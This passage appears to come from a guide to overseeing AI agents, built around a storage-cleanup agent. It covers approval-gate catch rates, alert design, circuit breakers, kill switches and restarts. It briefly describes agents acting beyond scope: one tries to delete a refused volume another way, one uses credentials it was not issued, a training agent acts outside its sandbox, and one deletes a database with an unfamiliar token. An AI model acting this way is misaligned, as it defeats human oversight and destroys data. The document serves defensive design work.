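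A command's text doesn't always show what it will do. "make clean" usually removes temporary build files, but a project can define it to delete the source code too. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Caper that runs each command in an isolated environment, shows a reviewing model what changed and undoes the command if the model rejects it. The paper tests Caper on pairs of tasks that use the same command, which runs harmful code in one task and harmless code in the other. When the reviewer saw the list of changes, it blocked 1.0% of the harmless tasks, compared with 61.8% without the list, and stopped the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks.

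Caper cannot try out permanently deleting a cloud volume, because nobody could undo the deletion. The storage team would have to rely on the gate's dry run.

### What a catch rate is worth to the storage team

Under the expected-cost rule, reviewing one permanent deletion is worth $50 times the catch rate. The table applies the experiments' catch rates to the storage-cleanup agent.

| Who reviewed, and what | Share caught | Benefit per review |
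|---|---|---|
| People after 50 or more prompts (Anthropic) | 5% | $2.50 |
| People, clearly dangerous commands (Anthropic) | 13.6% | $6.80 |
| People, hidden code defects (Dissanayake and colleagues) | 39.4% | $19.70 |
| People, 18 actions in plain language (Yan) | 59.6% | $29.80 |
| Auto mode, ambiguous requests (Ji and colleagues) | 19% | $9.50 |
| Auto mode, ambiguous requests (Yang and colleagues) | 46% | $22.90 |
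| Auto mode, clearly dangerous commands (Anthropic) | 89% | $44.50 |

None of these experiments involved storage volumes, so the figures only indicate a range. The type of action and how it is presented seem to matter about as much as whether the reviewer is a person or a model.

If a reviewer catches 13.6% of errors, a $5 human review gains only $1.80 after its cost, and at 5% it loses $2.50. Suppose one person reviews all 200 deletions in a night, catching 17% of the errors in the first 50 and 5% in the rest. The reviews would cost $1,000 and prevent about $800 in losses. Stopping after the first 50 would cost $250 and prevent $425 in losses.

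Automated review costs far less. Wu and colleagues report about two cents per task for their system, so automated review would be worthwhile even at the lowest catch rate in the table. Wrongly blocked deletions would add a little to the storage bill.

If auto mode caught 89% of the wrong deletions, the expected loss would fall from $10,000 a night to $1,100. Having a person review all 200 as well would cost another $1,000 but reduce the expected loss by only about $57, because people in Anthropic's study caught so few of the commands that auto mode had missed.

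### Which deletions a person should still review

Human reviewers are most useful where errors are concentrated, as in the earlier example where 20 flagged volumes account for 80% of the errors. The chance that deleting a flagged volume is wrong is 8 in 1,000, so the expected loss is $400 per deletion. A reviewer who catches only 13.6% of errors saves $54.40 per review, and one who catches 5% still saves $20. For the other 180 volumes, the expected loss is about $11 per deletion, so a reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors saves only $1.50 per review, less than the $5 the review costs.

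Reviewing fewer volumes may also make the reviewer more careful. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that asks a person about five actions a day with one that asks about five hundred. The second guard's routine requests use up the attention the person needs for the dangerous one, so it may be less safe than it seems. The paper models fatigue rather than testing people, so the storage team cannot use it to decide where to set the limit. Anthropic's results suggest keeping the limit well below 50 per session.

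If the storage team makes ordinary deletions reversible, it can let an automated reviewer check them against the written scope. Deleting tax archives or other rarely opened volumes would still need approval from someone who knows the data. That person should get the requests at the start of a session, a few at a time, with the reason for each warning at the top.

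## Writing alerts that replace someone noticing

On the morning of 1 August 2012, a system at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, sent staff 97 emails about a fault in the firm's trading software. The first went out at about 8:01, an hour and a half before the market opened, but nobody acted on any of them. When trading began, the software sent millions of unwanted orders over 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

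The *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) traces the fault to an incomplete release. A technician had copied new code to only seven of the eight servers that sent orders to the market. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old feature called Power Peg, and on the eighth server it still did. Power Peg was supposed to stop when it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the shares and did not retest the feature. The eighth server therefore kept sending orders after customers' orders had been filled, and 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades.

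The emails named the order-sending software and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not review them when they arrived. The SEC concluded that a procedure for feeding these messages into Knight's monitoring could have prevented the losses.

After the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But their monitoring screen did not display the limits or send alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where each one came from. In one attempted fix, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it was correctly installed, which switched on Power Peg there too.

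Knight settled without admitting or denying these findings, which were also made with hindsight. In Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), Allspaw cautions that a regulator can do its job by pointing out where actual work differed from prescribed work, without fully understanding what happened. An email at 8:01 that morning about a feature Knight had stopped using in 2003 may well have looked unimportant.

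### What makes a message an alert

An alert needs a condition that triggers it, an owner, a required action and a deadline. Factories and refineries have used a similar idea for decades. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021), a guide to the industrial alarm standard ISA-18.2, defines an alarm as a signal of a malfunction or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the HSE, sets out the principles that every alarm should have a defined response and that operators should have enough time to carry it out before the problem escalates.

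The table compares Knight's emails with an alert that the firm could have written before the release, without knowing which fault would occur.

| Part | Knight's emails | A possible alert |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | The error "Power Peg disabled" | Any new type of error from the order-sending software in the week after a release |
| Owner | A group of staff | The engineer in charge of the release |
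| Required action | None stated | Compare the code on all eight servers and disconnect any that differ |
| Deadline | None stated | 9:15; if nobody has resolved the error by then, keep the software disconnected when the market opens |

When an alert goes to a whole group, each member can assume that somebody else is dealing with it. The owner is still easy to overlook, because messaging a group feels safer than messaging one person. AWS's *Operational recovery and consumption monitoring* puts organisations at the lowest of five maturity levels if agent failures are handled "by whoever notices first", which relies on an implicit check.

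Email is also a poor channel for anything urgent. Brent Ozar complains in *SQL Server DBA's Guide to the Gitlab Outage* that far too many administrators automatically file all monitoring emails in a folder and look through it now and then. Google accepts only two ways of getting a person to act: a page, which interrupts the on-call engineer immediately, and a ticket, which goes into a queue for a working day.

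The engineer also needs enough context to start work. Google is introducing AI Alert, which intercepts an alert and spends about two minutes gathering information on recent releases, related anomalies and similar past incidents. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, it adds this information to the alert with links to the original data, and it cannot change anything in production. At Knight, the most useful addition would probably have been a note that engineers had been changing the order-sending software since 27 July.

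### Alerts on effects

An alert on effects fires when users start having problems. It is hard to decide how bad the problems must be to justify waking somebody, and many teams base that decision on a service level objective (SLO), such as 99.9% of requests succeeding over 30 days. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter of its site reliability workbook, recommends alerting on the burn rate, which is how fast a service uses up that budget.

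At a burn rate of 1, the service fails 0.1% of requests and uses the whole budget in 30 days, or 720 hours. At a burn rate of 14.4, it fails 1.44% of requests, and one hour uses 14.4/720 of the budget, or 2%. Google suggests the following starting points.

| Budget used | Period | Burn rate | Share of requests failing | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 hour | 14.4 | 1.44% | Page |
| 5% | 6 hours | 6 | 0.6% | Page |
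| 10% | 3 days | 1 | 0.1% | Ticket |

Simpler rules work badly. If a team sends an alert whenever errors exceed 0.1% over ten minutes, it could receive 144 alerts a day, ignore them all and still meet its objective. If it waits until errors have stayed above 0.1% for an hour, a total outage will use 140% of the month's error budget before the alert fires. Errors that come and go may never trigger that alert, because each brief recovery restarts the hour.

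Google also checks a period one twelfth as long as the main one. For the one-hour alert, the error rate must also exceed 1.44% over the past five minutes. The alert then stops about five minutes after the errors do, instead of continuing for most of an hour and confusing whoever is working on the problem.

Burn-rate alerts work poorly when traffic is low. If a service receives ten requests an hour, a single failure pushes the hourly burn rate to 100 and uses 13.9% of the month's budget. Google's remedies include generating artificial requests and monitoring several small services as one. Neither helps much with storage cleanup. An artificial request to read a deleted volume would fail whether or not the volume should have been deleted.

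The storage team can alert the on-call engineer after a single failed attempt to open a deleted volume, because nobody should be trying to open a volume that the agent correctly identified as unused. This alert catches a wrong deletion only when somebody next needs the data, which could be a year later for a tax archive.

Fixed alert thresholds are hard to set for products with very different customers, because an error rate that is normal for one customer may be a crisis for another. In a Google Cloud blog post, Malesevic and Heiser write that Google now supplements fixed thresholds with models that learn a service's regular behaviour and flag departures from it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that such models can flag a product launch or an ordinary shift in traffic as a failure.

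### Alerts on conduct

An alert on an agent's own conduct can fire before any user is harmed. Microsoft offers this in Entra ID Protection, part of its system for managing logins. The software builds a baseline of an agent's normal activity, then flags the agent if it tries to reach unfamiliar resources, signs in much more often than usual, or tries and fails to access something it has no permission to use. Microsoft labels all of these detections "offline", which suggests they run after the event, so a team shouldn't count on them to interrupt an action. Flagging an agent also doesn't block anything unless the team has set up a separate rule to do so.

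The storage team could start with four alerts on conduct, with illustrative thresholds.

| Condition | Owner | Required action | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent proposes more than 300 deletions in a night, when 200 is normal | Storage on-call engineer | Find out what changed in the agent's inputs | Before the first deletion |
| It proposes a volume from a team whose storage it has never handled | Head of that team | Confirm or reject the proposal | 17:00; if there is no answer, keep the volume |
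| The approval gate refuses it three times for the same volume | Storage on-call engineer | Read the log for attempts to delete the volume another way | 30 minutes |
| It uses a credential that the team did not issue to it | Security on-call engineer | Revoke the credential and trace where the agent got it | 5 minutes |

The data for these alerts should come from systems outside the agent, such as the cloud provider's access logs. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes a coding agent that, during training, did things nobody had asked for outside its intended sandbox. The team first learned of this from a burst of alerts from the cloud provider's firewall, and their training metrics had given no warning. The storage-cleanup agent's nightly report could similarly look normal after the agent had done something strange.

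A baseline also depends on what the agent was doing when the software learned it. If the agent has been reading the payroll team's volumes since its first day, the software will treat that as normal. The team running the agent should write down some limits itself, such as a list of accounts the agent may access.

### Alerts on absence

Some failures produce no message. In January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, deleted most of the live database while trying to work on a different server. When the team turned to the backups, it found files only a few bytes in size, according to the log that GitLab (2017) published during the outage.

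The backup software was supposed to send an email whenever a backup failed. Voss later wrote on a personal blog that an unrelated change to the company's email system had caused the receiving end to reject those emails for months. Nobody noticed, because no email arrived after a successful backup either.

With an alert on absence, the backup job sends a report each time it succeeds, and separate monitoring software alerts somebody if the report has not arrived by a set time. The alert then fires if the email system breaks, the job crashes or somebody accidentally switches the job off. The report should include a measured result, such as the size of the backup and whether a test file opened correctly. If GitLab's job had reported only that it had run, the report might have arrived every night even though the backup files were nearly empty.

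For the storage-cleanup agent, the report could list how many volumes it examined, how many it proposed deleting, how many it deleted, and how many requests the gate refused. If the report is due at 06:00 and has not arrived by 06:15, the on-call engineer checks the agent before its next run. The team should also expect a nightly report from the gate. If the agent's report lists 180 deletions and the gate's lists 150 approvals, some deletions bypassed the gate.

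Software that runs continuously usually sends a heartbeat instead, which is a short signal at regular intervals. If it sends one every minute and the monitoring software allows for two lost signals, the alert fires after about three minutes. With a shorter limit, the alert would catch failures sooner but would also fire whenever the network was slow.

The monitoring software can fail too. Friedrichsen quotes Bainbridge's advice that people who must notice rare events quickly need artificial help, "if necessary even alarms on alarms". A second system run by a different provider can raise an alert if the first stops sending a heartbeat. The second system also needs watching, but both would have to fail at once for a problem to go unseen.

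### Why an alert cannot replace an approval gate

Suppose a service fails completely after an hour without errors. With steady traffic, the error rate over the past hour takes about 52 seconds to reach the alert threshold of 1.44%. Someone then has to receive the alert, read it and decide what to do. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so it would have been over before an alert like this fired.

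A more sensitive alert would fire sooner. Google calculates that a rule with a ten-minute period and a 0.1% threshold detects a total outage in 0.6 seconds, but that rule can also fire 144 times a day. Even an immediate alert leaves the person too little time. The GitLab engineer noticed the mistake after "a second or two" and stopped the command, but by then only about 4.5 GB of roughly 300 GB remained.

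The storage-cleanup agent looks for volumes that nobody is using, so when it deletes the wrong one, the service's error rate will usually stay at zero. Alerts on the agent's actions can fire earlier, but only if it does something suspicious before the deletion. At PocketOS, the agent used the unfamiliar token in the same request that deleted the volume, so an alert on the token would not have given anyone time to intervene.

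Google similarly writes that the only way to defend a very strict reliability target is to design the system so that a total outage is very unlikely. A service with a monthly target of 99.999% uses up its error budget after 26 seconds of total outage, less time than many monitoring systems take to collect one measurement. If engineers first release a change to 1% of users, a fault that affects all of those users takes 43 minutes to use up the budget. Deleting ten volumes and waiting 15 minutes helps the storage team in a similar way, because a mistake that causes errors then affects at most ten volumes.

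A permanent deletion therefore needs an approval gate, however good the alerts are. Alerts are much more useful when somebody can undo the deletion. With the seven-day undo period, the expected loss is about $1,040 a night if one wrong deletion in ten still goes unnoticed. An alert on failed attempts to open deleted volumes would reduce that loss to about $540 if it halved the number of wrong deletions that go unnoticed.

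### False alarms and alarm floods

Google judges an alerting rule partly by its precision, the share of alerts that concern a significant event, and its recall, the share of significant events that trigger an alert. When mistakes are rare, even a good detector has low precision. Suppose an alert on conduct catches 90% of the storage-cleanup agent's wrong deletions and wrongly flags only 5% of the correct ones. With 200 deletions a night, it raises about ten false alarms a night but catches a wrong deletion about once every five or six nights, so only one alert in 57 is real. For half the alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one correct deletion in 1,100.

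An engineer who has seen 56 false alarms in a row may not look carefully at the next one. The team could use the detector to choose which deletions a person reviews the next morning, and page someone only for conditions that are almost never harmless, such as an unfamiliar credential.

Too many alerts at once can also hide the one that matters, even if they are all accurate. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* describes the 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales. Lightning had upset the plant, and alarms arrived every two or three seconds for several hours. The operators did not realize that liquid was building up in a vessel, which eventually overfilled. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms.

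Process plants now have numerical limits for alarms. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) gathers them from ISA-18.2, its international counterpart IEC 62682, and EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of industrial equipment users.

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Highest number of alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
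| Share of time in an alarm flood | Less than 1% | More than 2.5% |

An alarm flood begins when an operator receives more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The target of one alarm per ten minutes is based on the time an operator needs to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant respond. Chemical Engineering, a trade magazine, says people may be able to handle ten alarms in ten minutes for a short time, but only if the alarms are simple.

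These limits come largely from the experience of the companies on the standards committees, not from experiments, but they seem achievable. Reising and Montgomery (2005) studied 37 operator consoles in refining and petrochemicals and found that some but not all stayed below one alarm per ten minutes in normal operation. The figures in the table draw on the third edition of EEMUA 191. EEMUA published the fourth edition, *Alarm Systems*, in 2024.

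The IChemE Safety Centre advises industries without large central control rooms to adjust the numbers. An on-call engineer may be asleep when an alert arrives, and nobody could answer a page every ten minutes all night. The storage team should probably aim for at most a few pages a week.

Knight's 97 emails arrived between 8:01 and 9:30, an average of about 11 every ten minutes, which would count as an alarm flood by the process-industry definition. Sending each one to an engineer's phone instead of a neglected inbox would have made the phone ring about once a minute. All 97 described the same error, so monitoring software should have combined them into one alert with a count.

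Grouping repeated alerts is usually the quickest improvement. Plants start with "bad actors", the few alarms that repeat often and unnecessarily, and review the complete list only if that isn't enough. Software teams can also look for alerts that resolve themselves. *The One with Denia del Cid*, a Google podcast interview with one of the company's engineers, describes teams that felt overwhelmed by alerts. Del Cid's group uses a language model to sort their old tickets by cause, including those that closed automatically and perhaps never needed a person.

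Cutting noise matters even when every alert is genuine. The University of Cambridge's *GitLab Data Loss Incident Report* (2019) describes how somebody accidentally restored an old backup over the live system instead of a test copy. An unrelated spike in load masked the early warning signs for several minutes.

### Detectr and reports from users

Even carefully written alerts cover only the failures somebody thought of. Users will notice others, but their reports often reach the wrong person or sit in a queue. Del Cid says Google's engineers sometimes took a couple of days to look at a problem that customers had already described in support cases.

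Google's Detectr turns these complaints into alerts. It collects posts from social media, customer support, product forums and other places where people report problems. A language model first removes irrelevant posts and sorts the rest into categories. It then groups posts that seem to describe the same problem, discards groups that look like noise, and writes a structured report that goes to the appropriate team.

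Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that complaints have two advantages over measurements. The number of related complaints indicates how serious a problem is, and people rarely bother to complain about something trivial. A complaint also shows what the user was trying to do, which an error count does not.

Google's Cloud, Ads, YouTube and Search teams use Detectr, mainly to catch problems that their other alerts miss. Google credits it with reducing the impact of outages on customers by hundreds of hours in total, and it was the main way engineers learned of many outages. Google does not report how many false alarms Detectr raises or how many real outages it misses. Del Cid's group, which built an outage detector based on support cases, counts a detection as a success only if it comes before the ordinary alert would have fired. At the time of the interview, the tool had detected "a couple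 of outages", some of which the ordinary alerts had also caught.

Detectr needs many users, and a problem must affect some of them before it can be detected. A storage team has too few users for their complaints to form groups, but it can take each complaint seriously. Suppose Margaret, the accountant, writes to the help desk that she can't find last year's tax returns. Software can compare every complaint about missing files with the list of recent deletions, find the deleted volume "for-margaret", and page the storage engineer while the deletion can still be undone. Otherwise, the help desk might spend a week checking her password and network connection. Margaret has probably never heard of a storage volume, so the software has to check her complaint against the volume's owner and file names as well as its name.

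## Setting stop conditions and emergency stops

While an engineer looks into Margaret's complaint, the storage-cleanup agent may still be deleting volumes. A stop condition is a rule, set in advance, that halts the agent when a measurement reaches a limit. Engineers call the software that enforces it a circuit breaker, after the switch that cuts the power when an electrical circuit overloads. Once the breaker trips, the agent stays halted until somebody resets the breaker.

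A team can estimate how much a faulty agent could destroy before anyone stops it:

damage = rate × (time to detect + time to respond)

Suppose the agent can delete 30 volumes a minute, an alert fires at the first wrong deletion, and the on-call engineer needs 15 minutes to wake up, log in and stop the agent. The agent would finish a night's list of 200 volumes in under seven minutes, so even halving the engineer's response time would not save any of them. With a cap of 20 deletions an hour, the agent could delete only 20 volumes before the engineer stopped it, and the loss would be up to $1 million instead of $10 million.

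These figures assume that every deletion is wrong. On an ordinary night, about 1 in 1,000 deletions is wrong, and the cap doesn't prevent those errors because the agent still works through the whole list. The cap is meant for nights when a single fault makes most of the list wrong, for example when a broken monitor reports no traffic for any volume.

Detection is usually the weak part of the formula. If nobody notices the fault until morning, the agent, capped at 20 volumes an hour, deletes all 200 in about nine hours. A cap only gives an alert or a person more time to catch the problem.

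### Diskerase

Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes a failure in which software erased disks faster than anyone could react. Google kept some of its machines in other companies' data centres, close to users. When it retired a rack of these machines, automation overwrote all their disks in a step called Diskerase.

One rack's retirement failed after its disks had been erased. To debug the failure, engineers restarted the process from the beginning. The automation looked for machines in the rack that still needed erasing, correctly found none, and sent Diskerase an empty filter. Diskerase treated an empty filter as "all machines", and within minutes it had wiped nearly every machine Google had at those sites.

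Few users noticed, because Google's own data centres had enough spare capacity to serve them, slightly more slowly. Reinstalling the machines took most of two days. Over the following weeks, Google made these changes:

- It audited its automation and added sanity checks.
- It added rate limits.
- It made the retirement process idempotent, meaning that running it twice has the same effect as running it once.

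An engineer wiping disks by hand would probably have stopped at the second rack to ask why it was on the list. The storage team needs a check for empty filters, which would catch this bug, and a rate limit, which also protects against bugs nobody has anticipated. Its executor, the program that holds the deletion credentials, should reject any request that has a blank filter or matches far more volumes than expected.

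### Choosing caps and budgets

To choose a cap, the team can divide the largest loss it could bear by the longest time a fault might run before somebody stops it. If it could survive losing 20 volumes and a fault might run for an hour, the cap is 20 volumes an hour. If the fault might run for two hours, the cap has to be 10 an hour, which is too low to finish the nightly list in one night. The team then has to detect faults sooner, delete less or accept a larger possible loss.

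The executor should count deletions over the past 60 minutes rather than by clock hour, so that the agent can't delete 20 volumes at 10:59 and another 20 at 11:00. Podala Narasimha recommends rate limits for each agent, tool and session. The team should add a shared total, because five copies of the agent, each limited to 20 deletions an hour, could together delete 100 volumes an hour, and an agent might reset its count by starting a new session.

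Stop conditions must also account for how much data is deleted. PocketOS lost its database to one deletion, which any cap on the number of deletions would have allowed. A second limit could cap the amount of data deleted, such as 2% of any one team's storage in a night. A percentage limit would also have interrupted Diskerase early.

A cap limits how fast an agent works, while a budget limits how much it does in total. Podala Narasimha proposes budgets for tool calls, changes, spending and tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. Without a budget, an agent can stay under its hourly cap and still repeat the same actions all night without making progress. In one of the paper's examples, an agent makes an outage worse by repeatedly restarting an application when the fault is in a database that the application depends on. Podala Narasimha considers such loops the most likely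 harm in practice because they don't require an attacker, but offers no measurements.

A budget stops a loop only when the allowance runs out, so the paper adds a circuit breaker that can stop the agent sooner. It trips after repeated failed repairs of the same object, after repeated refusals, or when a change does not improve the measurement that prompted it. For example, if the agent restarts an application because 5% of requests are failing, and 5% are still failing ten minutes later, the agent stops and hands over to a person, even if its budget allows nine more restarts.

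The team should base a budget on what the agent normally uses. If the storage-cleanup agent makes about 1,000 tool calls a night, a limit of 1,500 leaves room for a list that takes more calls than usual. For spending, the team should track the agent's usage as it happens, because cloud bills can lag by hours. It should also hold back a small part of the budget so that the agent can finish recording its last change.

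### Halting after repeated refusals

Claude Code stops and escalates to the user when its automated reviewer has refused three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If no person is present, it ends the run. Anthropic describes this as a backstop against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want, but does not explain how it chose the numbers.

It does explain why one refusal is not enough. The reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, so if each false alarm ended the session, a session with 200 reviewed actions would have a 55% chance of ending because of one. Instead, a false alarm usually leads to one retry. Three false alarms in a row would be extremely rare if they were independent, and 20 in total would take about 5,000 harmless actions to accumulate.

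The same limits would work badly with a stricter reviewer. Anthropic's quick filter alone would wrongly hold about 17 of the storage-cleanup agent's 200 nightly deletions. If the run stopped after three holds in a row or 20 in total, these false alarms alone would stop it on about three nights in ten. Raising the limits to four and 30 would reduce that to about one night in 100. Both rates would be somewhat higher in practice, because false alarms probably cluster when the filter reviews similar volumes.

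Allowing several attempts also makes it more likely that the reviewer will miss an action it should block. At the full reviewer's 17% miss rate, an agent that makes three attempts has a 43% chance of getting at least one through, if the reviewer judges each independently. The attempts would resemble each other, so the true figure is probably lower. For permanent deletions, a single refusal could put that volume off limits for the night while the agent continues with the others. A false alarm would then mean paying for one more day of storage.

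None of this helps if the first dangerous action succeeds, as it did at PocketOS.

### Halting a staged rollout

In a staged rollout, a team applies a change to a small share of users or machines, checks the effect and then extends the change in steps. Software can halt the rollout if errors exceed a set limit. The limit has to be low enough to catch a fault but high enough that random variation doesn't trigger a halt.

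Suppose a service normally fails 0.1% of requests, so a rollout's first stage, which handles 1,000 requests, should see about one failure. If the rollout halts at five failures, chance alone will halt about one stage in 270. A fault that raises the failure rate to 1% would halt the rollout 97% of the time, but one that raises it to 0.3% would do so only 18% of the time. Catching the smaller fault reliably requires more requests and a longer wait. The software should also compare the changed machines with unchanged ones, so that an unrelated network problem doesn't halt the rollout.

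Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect these waits to become a bottleneck as AI increases the number of changes. They want automated checks that assess a system's health at machine speed, including checks on data pipelines that catch bad output before other systems use it. Better checks can help, but a service that receives ten requests an hour will still take days to show a small rise in errors.

The early stages are even less informative for storage cleanup, because a wrongly deleted archive may cause no errors for a year. The team can instead have the agent detach each volume, wait 30 days and request permanent deletion only if nobody has tried to open it.

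The table collects possible limits for the agent.

| Measurement | Illustrative limit | When the agent reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 20 deletions in any 60 minutes | Further deletions wait |
| Size | 2% of one team's storage in a night | The run ends |
| Tool calls | 1,500 in a night | The run ends after the agent records its last change |
| Refusals | One for the same volume | The volume stays for the night |
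| Refusals | Four in a row or 30 in total | The run ends |
| Failed attempts to open a deleted or detached volume | One | The run ends and the on-call engineer gets an alert |

### The outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, outages hit Microsoft's email service, US air traffic, several banks and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA). Officials ruled out cyberattacks. The US intelligence director, Jay Clayton, said companies were patching security flaws on a much larger scale than before, according to Deutscher's *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (2026). AI had made such flaws easy to find. Microsoft alone fixed more than 1,200 that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier (The Straits Times, *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say*, 2026).

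The evidence for a link is strongest for the banks and the NSA. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team blamed botched patching for both. Betz (2026) reports in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* that the bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, also attributed recent banking glitches to real-time security patching.

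None of this coverage describes these organisations skipping their staged rollouts. The closest statements are about testing and volume. A security executive told Reuters that emergency patches often go into core systems within hours "without the full testing cycle". *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a Washington Sun report in which a congressional official said that organisations were pushing through "a lot of patches all at once". That could mean many patches in a short time or one patch reaching every server together, and staging mainly protects against the second.

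Staging a security patch also leaves the machines patched last exposed for longer. But attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of the about 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026. Even allowing for undetected attacks, many patches could probably wait for an ordinary staged rollout.

The Microsoft outage was a different kind of failure. Microsoft (2026) traced it to a hidden defect in the servers that connect users to its email service. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) explains that a July Windows fix introduced the defect and ran for more than three months without trouble. Laboratory tests had missed the defect because they used less powerful machines and different traffic. A staged rollout in July would very likely have missed it too, since it appeared only under heavy load.

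Safety automation also needs stop conditions. On 12 November, some capacity was already out of use, Microsoft had moved Teams traffic onto the same servers, and North American demand was at its peak. As servers locked up, an automatic safety system moved their traffic to healthy ones, which then locked up too. In under two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding. A limit on how much traffic the system could send to each remaining server would have turned some users away but might have kept the service running for others.

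### Stopping every agent at once

Engineers also need a way to stop agents in situations that no rule covers. Google's control software has an emergency "Red Button", which can pause all agent actions under way, block new ones, or withdraw permission to act without approval across the whole company. The last option suits a large, confusing outage in which the agents may still be useful but engineers want to approve each step.

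A manual stop must work without the agent's cooperation. Podala Narasimha's kill switch is a single action that carries out these steps:

1. Revoke or replace the agent's credentials.
2. Shut down its running copies.
3. Cut off its network access.
4. End its sessions with the gateway that passes on its requests.

In that design, every action goes through the gateway, so revoking the agent's identity stops its actions even if the program keeps running. In other designs, the team needs to check how quickly revocation takes effect, because some cloud systems issue temporary credentials that remain valid until they expire, even after revocation. At 30 per minute, a credential with an hour left would permit 1,800 more deletions. The executor should therefore also check an on/off setting before every action.

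Stopping an agent does not undo a command that the cloud provider has already carried out. An emergency stop button is useful for interrupting a long series of actions, and a cap on actions limits how many the agent can take before somebody presses the button.

AWS warns against keeping emergency procedures on the infrastructure they are meant to work around. If the instructions for stopping the agent are in a help system that the agent runs, they may be unavailable when somebody needs them. Any on-call engineer should be able to use the emergency stop without asking a manager, since an unnecessary stop usually does little harm, but restarting the agent should be harder.

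### Half-finished changes and restarting

An agent may be in the middle of a change when it stops. To remove one volume, the storage-cleanup agent might detach it from its server, make a final backup, delete the volume and update the ownership record. If the agent stops after detaching the volume, the data is safe but somebody may be unable to reach it. If it stops during the backup, an engineer could later mistake the incomplete file for a good copy. If it stops just after deleting the volume, the record still lists a volume that no longer exists, and the next run will end with an unfamiliar error when the agent tries to delete it again.

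The executor should therefore record each step before attempting it and the result afterwards. An engineer can then list the unfinished changes and decide whether to complete or reverse each one. Until then, the safe course is to keep every remaining volume and backup and make no further changes. Reversing everything automatically would let software make more changes before anyone knows what went wrong.

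For faulty code, Papapanagiotou and colleagues prefer feature flags to a full rollback. Feature flags are settings that turn off one part of a program while the rest keeps running. They also want AI to write targeted patches quickly. But a patch written during an outage needs its own staged rollout, or it could cause another outage.

The head of the storage team, or a named deputy, should decide when the agent may restart. That person needs to see:

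- the cause of the stop, with evidence
- a list of unfinished changes, all resolved
- a dry run of the next batch that matches the expected number of volumes
- confirmation that the limits are still in force

Diskerase wiped machines at Google during a restart meant to diagnose a smaller failure, so the agent should get its deletion credentials back only after someone has evidence of why the agent went wrong. If nobody can find the cause, the agent can keep investigating volumes and drafting proposals without permission to delete anything.

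The agent also shouldn't clear its backlog all at once. After three nights off, 600 volumes may be waiting for deletion. Their approvals will have expired and some may be in use again, so the first run could be limited to five deletions. Microsoft's engineers had a similar problem with email servers. Waiting traffic overloaded each server as soon as they restarted it, so they brought servers back in batches, beginning with Asia Pacific. The disruption lasted from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026).

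### When stopping does harm

Stopping is worthwhile if the damage it is likely to prevent exceeds its cost. Let q be the chance that the alarm is real, D the further damage that a stop would prevent, and S the cost of stopping. The agent should stop when

q × D > S

Stopping the storage-cleanup agent after 20 deletions costs about $148, which covers keeping the other 180 volumes for a day ($48) and an hour of an engineer's time ($100). If the whole deletion list is wrong, the stop prevents a loss of up to $9 million. Stopping therefore saves money on average even if the chance of that fault is only 1 in 60,000.

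By contrast, stopping an agent that adds servers during busy periods can cost far more than letting it run. Starting 100 unneeded servers at $2 an hour each wastes $50 in 15 minutes. If the agent stops at peak time and the service goes down, 15 minutes could cost $15,000 at the earlier rate of $1,000 a minute. The team should limit how many servers the agent can add, leave it running below that limit and prevent it from removing any while the alarm is active.

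Stopping midway is sometimes worse than finishing or never starting. If an agent is moving a database from one server to another, halting it could leave both copies accepting changes, or neither. The team should mark such steps in advance so that the agent must complete or reverse them before it stops. The team also needs a fallback for work that can't wait. AWS recommends rehearsed instructions that let people do the job without the agent. At Knight Capital, a hasty attempt to fix the trading software increased the losses, which suggests choosing the fallback before the emergency.

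### Limits that trip too often

One false stop a week would cost the storage team about $7,700 a year at $148 each, far less than a single wrong deletion. The bigger danger is that an engineer who has reset the breaker 30 times without finding a fault will probably reset it again without looking, or raise the limit until it never trips. No experiment cited so far measured this effect for circuit breakers, but it would resemble approval fatigue.

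The team can make stops rarer by matching the response to the evidence. A slightly unusual number of proposals could trigger a 15-minute pause and an automatic check, with the agent continuing if the check finds nothing wrong. An unfamiliar credential should trip the breaker immediately. Each reset should record what the engineer found, so that the team can see which limits mostly catch harmless events. It is reasonable to raise the tool-call budget if the nightly list has grown from 200 to 280 because the company has more servers, but not just because the breaker tripped again.

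### Legal duties to be able to stop

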